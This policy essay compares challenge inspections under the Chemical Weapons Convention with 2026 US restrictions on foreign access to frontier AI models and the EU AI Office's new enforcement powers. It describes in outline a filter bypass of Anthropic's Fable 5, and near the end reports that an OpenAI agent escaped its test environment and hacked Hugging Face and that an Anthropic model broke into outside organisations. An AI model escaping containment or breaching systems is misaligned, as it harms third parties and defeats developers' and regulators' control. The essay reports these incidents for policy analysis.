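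The treaty annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the deadlines for inspecting a site that the accused government has not declared.

| Deadline, counted from the team's arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the accused government which site it will inspect |
| 12 hours after | The government starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
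| 24 hours after | The government accepts the boundary that the accuser drew or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the site, where they can film the exits and sample air and soil outside the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The inspectors get access inside the accuser's boundary, even if the two sides still disagree about where the line should run |

The inspectors then have 84 hours to finish, unless the host agrees to more. At a plant the government has already declared, they should reach the boundary within a day and enter after a short briefing.

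The accused government may therefore have five days between the warning and the inspectors' first look inside. It could burn papers and drive small items away, perhaps in private cars, which the inspectors are not allowed to search. Removing a production line or every trace of nerve agent would be much harder.

The factory may have secrets unrelated to weapons, so the treaty provides for "managed access". The host can cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers. It can insist that a chemical analysis show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the inspectors do not learn, for example, the recipe for a new pesticide. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the inspectors may have to choose a sample of them to inspect. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, such as partly uncovering a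 piece of equipment or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

This compromise works for chemicals because a swab can detect nerve agent while revealing little else. An inspector of AI developers would lose far more information if the host logged off the computers.

The inspectors report what they found and how far the host state cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so.

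### Why no government has asked for one

An accuser has to explain why it is suspicious, which could expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim innocence, even if it had used the five days to hide evidence. The Council could also make an accuser that abused the procedure pay some of the cost, and the accused might demand an inspection in return. Governments have usually preferred to ask questions privately. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with resolving a range of lesser failures through informal clarification and technical help.

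Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites there after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection might have shown what was in the buildings, but it would not have punished anyone for Douma, which was the purpose of the strikes.

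The US Senate, as one of its conditions for joining the treaty, required the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if there is persuasive information that another member's violation threatens American security. The United States has since accused Syria and Russia of breaking the treaty but has never requested a challenge inspection.

### How the treaty passed the US Senate

American chemical companies supported a treaty that would open their own plants to inspection. Their main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections. They helped shape the treaty's protection for trade secrets and the thresholds that exempt small producers. The ban itself cost them little because hardly any of them made money from chemical weapons. An inspectorate for frontier AI, by contrast, would examine the main product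 of the companies it inspected.

The treaty also gave countries a commercial reason to join. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a certificate of the buyer's intended use. Outside the treaty, the United States would have faced these limits in its trade with Germany and Japan, and the trade group estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The inducement worked because most other industrial countries were joining. But Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

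The United States also gave up little militarily by joining the treaty. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same.

Even so, ratification was difficult. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, opposed the treaty and doubted that anyone could verify it. The committee nevertheless recommended approval in 1996, with seven conditions and eleven declarations (*Senate Executive Report 104-33*). Supporters postponed the vote that September because they were unsure of winning. The next version of the resolution had 33 conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the White House accepted 28, and senators struck out the other five one by one. One of the five would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify.

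The Senate approved the treaty, with 28 conditions, by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Clinton (1997) wrote in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern".

### The discretion that Washington kept

The conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached to ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention bind the president, and several limit what inspectors can do in the United States. No sample collected there may go to a laboratory abroad, so other governments must trust American laboratories to report on an American plant. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials must first get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and a judge might not consider a foreign government's suspicion sufficient.

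The Senate's conditions also cap the annual American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, with some exceptions. If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the United States must withhold half its contribution until the director-general lifts the employee's immunity or the company gets satisfaction.

The Senate also insisted on keeping American export controls and those of the Australia Group, through which governments informally coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports. The president must certify every year that the group still works, and FAS (2020), an association of American scientists, reported one such certificate 23 years after the vote. So a country that joins the treaty and accepts inspection has no guarantee that the United States will sell it chemicals or equipment.

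Congress went further in its October 1998 law implementing the treaty. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* bars any inspection in the United States that the American government has not authorised. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The treaty has no such exception, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so a refusal could put the United States in breach. Critics also feared that other countries would copy the clause.

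These reservations matter most for challenge inspections, none of which has ever taken place. Inspectors have still made routine visits to ordinary American chemical plants since 2000 and monitored the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States accepted regular checks of activities it had declared, but kept the right to decide whether to allow a surprise visit to a secret site.

### Stockpiles, Syria and the power to name perpetrators

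Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent, nearly all of it Russian or American. The treaty's original deadline for destroying these stocks was 2007, and members extended it to 2012 for Russia and the United States. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Other members tolerated the delays because both countries were making visible progress under inspection, and because they could hardly have forced either country to go faster.

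The OPCW can only verify the destruction of weapons it knows about. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away for destruction. SIPRI notes that Syria's declared programme was thought to be gone by 2016, but that OPCW investigations later proved repeated use of chemical weapons from 2014 onwards.

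At first, OPCW investigators in Syria could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. The UN Security Council created a joint team with the OPCW in 2015 to identify those responsible. After the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017.

Britain then proposed letting the OPCW itself, where no state has a veto, assign blame. On 27 June 2018 the Conference agreed by 82 votes to 24, more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Russia, Iran and Syria were among those voting against. The vote gave the OPCW a power that a permanent member of the Security Council had just blocked. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, but it could not stop the investigators from publishing their findings.

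The new team held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, including the one on Douma, which killed 43 people. It also blamed the Islamic State group for an attack in 2015. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights, which it had never done to a member before. That was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons, and President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

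The new Syrian government invited OPCW inspectors to look for what Assad had hidden. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW had questioned gaps in Assad's declarations for a decade, but it needed a cooperative government to find those bombs.

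Russia has faced even less punishment than Syria. Several governments accuse its troops in Ukraine of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin found in frogs. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Russia has faced "no meaningful penalties" through the OPCW. Russia did lose its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election, but remains a member with a vote in the Conference.

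### How members discipline the agency

The OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, was unanimously re-elected in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani believed that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and because abstentions did not count, the votes of about a third of the members were enough to remove him.

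In 2003, after Bustani had been replaced, an international labour tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. The treaty forbids governments from instructing the director-general, but it did not prevent a large contributor from assembling a majority to dismiss him.

A large contributor can also stop paying. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a September letter in which nonproliferation experts urged the United States to pay the $17 million it owed for 2026, about a fifth of a budget it had voted for. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned in the summer that the organization might have to cancel routine inspections. Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the missing money endangered the search for weapons in Syria just as the search was making progress.

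By late November the United States had still not paid in full, and the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that Sabrina Dallafior, director-general since July, told staff that operations would pause in December. Under the treaty, a member normally loses its vote once its debts reach two years of contributions. The US Senate declared in 1997 that the United States should keep its vote if Congress fails to provide the money.

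## The United States and foreign access to American models in 2026

No treaty limits how the US government decides which foreigners may use American AI models, whereas on chemical weapons the United States accepted a common rule and then reserved exceptions to it. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban 18 days later. Allies asked for reliable access to such models but did not get it. By the autumn, American officials were also influencing which organisations got access to new models first and, for a few weeks, whether British government testers could have access before release.

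### The abandoned Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had tried to settle such questions in advance by sorting countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy hardly any. All other countries, including Kenya, faced limits on quantity. The rule placed similar controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies based in the United States or the eighteen allied countries could store these weights in most of the world without an individual licence, while other companies generally needed one.

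Governments in the middle group resented the rule. Poland and Portugal were in that group, although France and Germany, their partners in the EU's single market, were among the eighteen. But any government could look up which group it was in, and the rule did not restrict hosted access. A Kenyan hospital could send questions to a model in an American data centre whatever group Kenya belonged to.

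In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department stopped enforcing the rule and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed several possibilities, including a stricter worldwide licensing scheme with no tiers. The government next restricted a model in June 2026, by writing to a single company.

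### The executive order and the letter

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress traces Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June to that announcement. The order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government a model before other partners get it. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. It did not mention allied governments.

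The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers stayed out or if the review was too short to find the risks. Ten days after the order, the government turned to a power that did not depend on voluntary participation.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to defend computer systems. Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*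 (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's filters, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company, under export law, to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

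The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

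Anthropic later reviewed the Amazon report with the government. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could write the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report. These included Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, foreign spies could have got elsewhere anything the order kept from them. A more general bypass would have been far more serious, because it might have given Fable's public users the abilities of Mythos. Nobody had found one, though Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually.

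On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models.

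| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | American organisations on the government's list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic made concessions to get the restrictions lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and offered staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick tied the lifting of the restrictions to such cooperation in his letter.

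Foreign users of Mythos were still worse off than before. The letter of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic no longer legally needed permission, but it was still seeking the government's agreement. It wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners.

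### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The Commerce Department often sends companies an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal grounds for this letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such use in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military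 intelligence* (2026).

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this odd, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. The government could answer that a spy can work through a front company in a friendly country, and that Anthropic could not establish its users' nationality, let alone their employers. That difficulty is real, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any powerful software that people use online.

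Members of Congress also questioned the procedure in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June. They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it names an emerging technology, and what the factual basis was for the alleged risk.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers: the weights, the model's more dangerous outputs, and any use of the model.

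Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but customers abroad never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company needed to repair the safeguards.

It is less certain that the export regulations cover a model's outputs. They define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks are among those items. If Fable wrote attack code for someone in Minsk, the answer might therefore count as an export. This argument supports blocking certain answers, but not blocking a clinic in Lyon that wants a letter translated, unless the filters are so weak that the only safe course is to block everyone. The legal question then depends on how well the filters work, which the government and Anthropic disagreed about.

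The widest reading, that any remote use is an export, contradicts the Commerce Department's earlier advice to companies. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that a foreigner who uses software over the internet has not received an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The bill is good but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

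Whether hosted access counts as an export matters more to other countries than the Diffusion Rule's treatment of weights did. Few foreign organisations would ever hold a frontier model's weights, but many ministries, banks and hospitals use American models over the internet. If hosted access is an export, the commerce secretary can cut any of them off by writing a letter to the provider.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued mainly that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted, including those in the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the order a week later, which left little for a court to stop. He did not have to concede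 that his reading of the law was wrong, so the government can rely on it again.

### What the allies sought at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the shutdown. Diplomats told Reuters that leaders were discussing a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models. One of the diplomats, quoted in Arab News, said the partners might be countries or companies. Much of the discussion was with Lutnick around the opening dinner. A White House official would say only that the administration had an open line to its allies.

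President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, pressed the matter hardest. He planned to ask for European access, had already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had arranged to meet executives from OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Although the companies run the models, the order of 12 June barred Anthropic from serving any French user without an American licence. The European Union separately wanted access to Mythos to study how the model might affect its own security.

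Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India also attended, although India is not in the G7. The French hosts invited the head of an Indian AI company and AI executives from every G7 country to the session with the American developers. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members wanted to depend less on the United States even as they asked it for access.

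The leaders agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing models. They also asked an existing group of cybersecurity experts to exchange more information. These commitments amount to advice and standards, the two lowest rungs on the ladder of powers. None of them gives an ally the right to use a model or to be consulted before losing access. Reports after the summit described an American-led coalition built around a trusted-partner programme, and Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

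The United States set the terms for the progress that came. The trusted partners in Lutnick's letter of 26 June were organisations in the United States. In September, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and repeated that it was working with the government to add others at home and abroad. Three months after Evian, foreign partners were still waiting for the newest version of the model that had prompted the talks.

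The trusted-partner idea never bound the American government. In practice, a trusted partner was an organisation on a list that officials in Washington could change unilaterally. In CoCom, each ally could veto what the others sold, even though the United States was by far the strongest member. At Evian the allies could only make requests, and their most visible reason for making them disappeared when Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

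### Approved lists and an unpublished framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model to go through the government. OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

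OpenAI gave the government the names of the partners in its limited release of 26 June, and officials cleared a general release twelve days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the limited release "bad news" and told staff in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post written on the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the voluntary order had turned out to be an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, usually on the other side of such debates, takes a similar view.

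Officials have also influenced which organisations get a model early. Anthropic has a list of such organisations under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has one under a similar programme called Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that both lists now needed the government's approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that decisions on the "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. This reply appears to contradict the account given to CNBC, since the scope of a release surely includes who gets it.

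On 4 August the administration met technology executives to finish the framework the June order called for. The framework covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The review therefore excludes open models, which a foreign country could keep using if it lost access to closed ones.

The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner's list of open questions included which models the framework covers and who may read it. Participating developers presumably know what officials expect, but a hospital network in Kenya, or the ministry that supervises it, cannot find out which safeguards would qualify the network for early access.

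Secrecy also makes the system harder to challenge. An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory licence for AI models without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. But a customer left off an early-access list because of a telephone call has much less evidence to bring to court than Legion, which had an order to challenge.

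On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading companies signed a more public document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised robust internal controls and an independent outside auditor to assess them. A committee of each company's board would consider the auditors' reports. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

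Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. No foreign government signed, and the audit reports go to the audited companies' boards. A foreign ministry that relies on one of these models would learn of a problem only if the company or the US government chose to disclose it.

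### Britain's testers lose early access and regain it

Britain had more to lose than most allies. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and leading developers had voluntarily let it do so before release. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, which took thousands of hours across all the teams involved.

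In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the second time in about a month that it had not submitted a model for testing there (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

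A senior American official said the government wanted to be sure that its own systems were secure before partners received a model. The June order had provided for the same sequence. Asked why the United States should go first, the official began, "Because they're American companies". The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software can find them in American networks, and every additional organisation that holds it early is another place it could leak from.

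Waiting also has drawbacks for the United States. A second team of testers often finds problems the first missed, and these are easier to fix before a model has users. If the American review takes up all the time before release, the British institute can't test the model until after it is released, when criminals can already use it.

The White House could drop the 2026 restriction at any time because it was based on a request. By contrast, when Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946, loosening that restriction took a new statute.

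On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position on Britain's testing of American models. Developers could again give the institute early access without falling out with the administration, according to Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed the report. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which suggests that the administration was becoming more concerned about safety in general.

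The developers are again free to give Britain access, but they can still decline, and the administration can again ask them to stop. Conner's question about whether the unpublished framework allows such sharing was still open two days after the Telegraph's report. The institute does part of an inspector's job, as described in the first section, but only while an American company and the US government agree to give it access.

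### The case for discretion and the case against

An official who learns that a public model can break into hospital networks cannot wait months for rule-making, let alone for a vote in an international council. The Anthropic letter took effect within hours, faster than any other arrangement in this history.

Discretion also lets the government keep sensitive information secret. If it published the exact score at which a model becomes too dangerous to share, a developer could train its next model to score just below it. Publishing the details of a bypass would help others copy it. Some of the evidence against a foreign user may come from intelligence that officials cannot reveal.

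Finally, hostile states could misuse the model. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An intelligence service that obtained it through a careless partner could do great harm before anyone noticed. A state that expects to be the main target has a reasonable claim to decide who gets the model first.

These arguments justify a temporary power to act quickly and keep some evidence secret, but they do less to justify having no published criteria. Anthropic had no specific written account of the danger even while it was shutting its models down, so secrecy slowed the repair that the government wanted. The government could publish what it looks for in a partner, such as identity checks and secure log storage, while keeping its tests of models classified. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could go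 further and publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Either step would leave the final decision with the US government.

Several critics of the June order accept that the government should have some power to restrict models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

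Favouritism was a plausible worry in this case. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Officials may have acted purely on security grounds, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor an ally could check whether they had.

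A more practical concern for foreign customers is whether they can rely on an American model at all. Bitter argues that the shutdown exposed how dependent the other G7 countries are, and points to large public programmes meant to reduce that dependence. Some of these are weak evidence for the effect of the ban, since the EU's InvestAI dates from early 2025 and France's PROQCIMA, a quantum computing programme, is older. The June order may still have strengthened the case for such spending.

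The restrictions could also help Chinese developers. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that they threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies a victory in foreign markets. A bank in Nairobi, for example, can choose between a stronger American model that might suddenly become unavailable and a weaker Chinese one that it can run on its own computers for as long as it likes. The weaker model may be good enough for routine work, but it may not be good enough to find security holes before an attacker does, and this is the use for which the United States restricts access most tightly.

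It is still unclear how many buyers will switch, and 18 days without Fable 5 provide little evidence. But the American government was aware of the risk. Three days into the ban, Rozenshtein wrote that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long delay could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That commercial interest gave foreign customers of Fable 5 some protection in June, but it did not help the Glasswing partners abroad who were waiting for Mythos.

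## The EU AI Office and its powers over AI models

The European Union could not reverse the American cut-off of June 2026, but seven weeks later it gained legal power over the same companies. Since 2 August its AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models and tell it to take a model off the European market. No other international body has such powers over frontier models. However, the Office cannot make a foreign government allow a model into Europe.

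### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models can do many tasks, like those behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

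The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Engineers usually estimate the figure like this:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data

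A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much computation in about three days, so the rule now covers many models well behind the frontier. The abandoned American rule on weights had a threshold ten times as high. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation.

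A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

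Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral, have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet the rules, but Meta has not. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

### From a request for documents to a recall

National regulators enforce much of the AI Act, but only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. The table follows the text of *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* as published by the Commission.

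| Tool | What the Commission can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | Access to the model for its own staff or outside experts, including source code | The documents were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Compliance with the basic duties, or new safeguards against a systemic risk | For new safeguards, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
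| Removal | That the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

If the Office suspected that a chatbot's model was helping criminals break into hospital networks, it would probably begin by talking to the developer, since the European Commission calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice". If the talks failed, it could demand the developer's test results and then run its own tests. The developer might offer to add a filter, and the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case.

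No member state can veto any of this. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, but it does not need their agreement. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The official text sets the same 3 per cent maximum for every offence, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access.

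The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can request new safeguards, but it sets less specific conditions for removing a model, which is the harshest measure. A court would presumably still expect the Commission to show that nothing milder would work. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does this by asking the company to act, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Office cannot switch off a model in an American data centre, and a recall would have little effect on an open model.

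### What the Office has done since August 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, just before these powers took effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. They did not delay the Office's powers over general-purpose models, and they expanded what it supervises. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office also oversees products whose maker built the underlying model. This would include ChatGPT.

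The Office first used its new powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Office had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

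Virkkunen did not name the developers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

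Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research and development before a model's release fall outside the law. If a model escapes during testing, its developer can therefore argue that the Office has no authority over it until it goes on sale. That would be a serious gap, because a model can do harm before it is sold. The Commission could respond that a company already selling advanced models in Europe must manage their risks throughout development, but the courts have not settled when a successor counts as a separate model.

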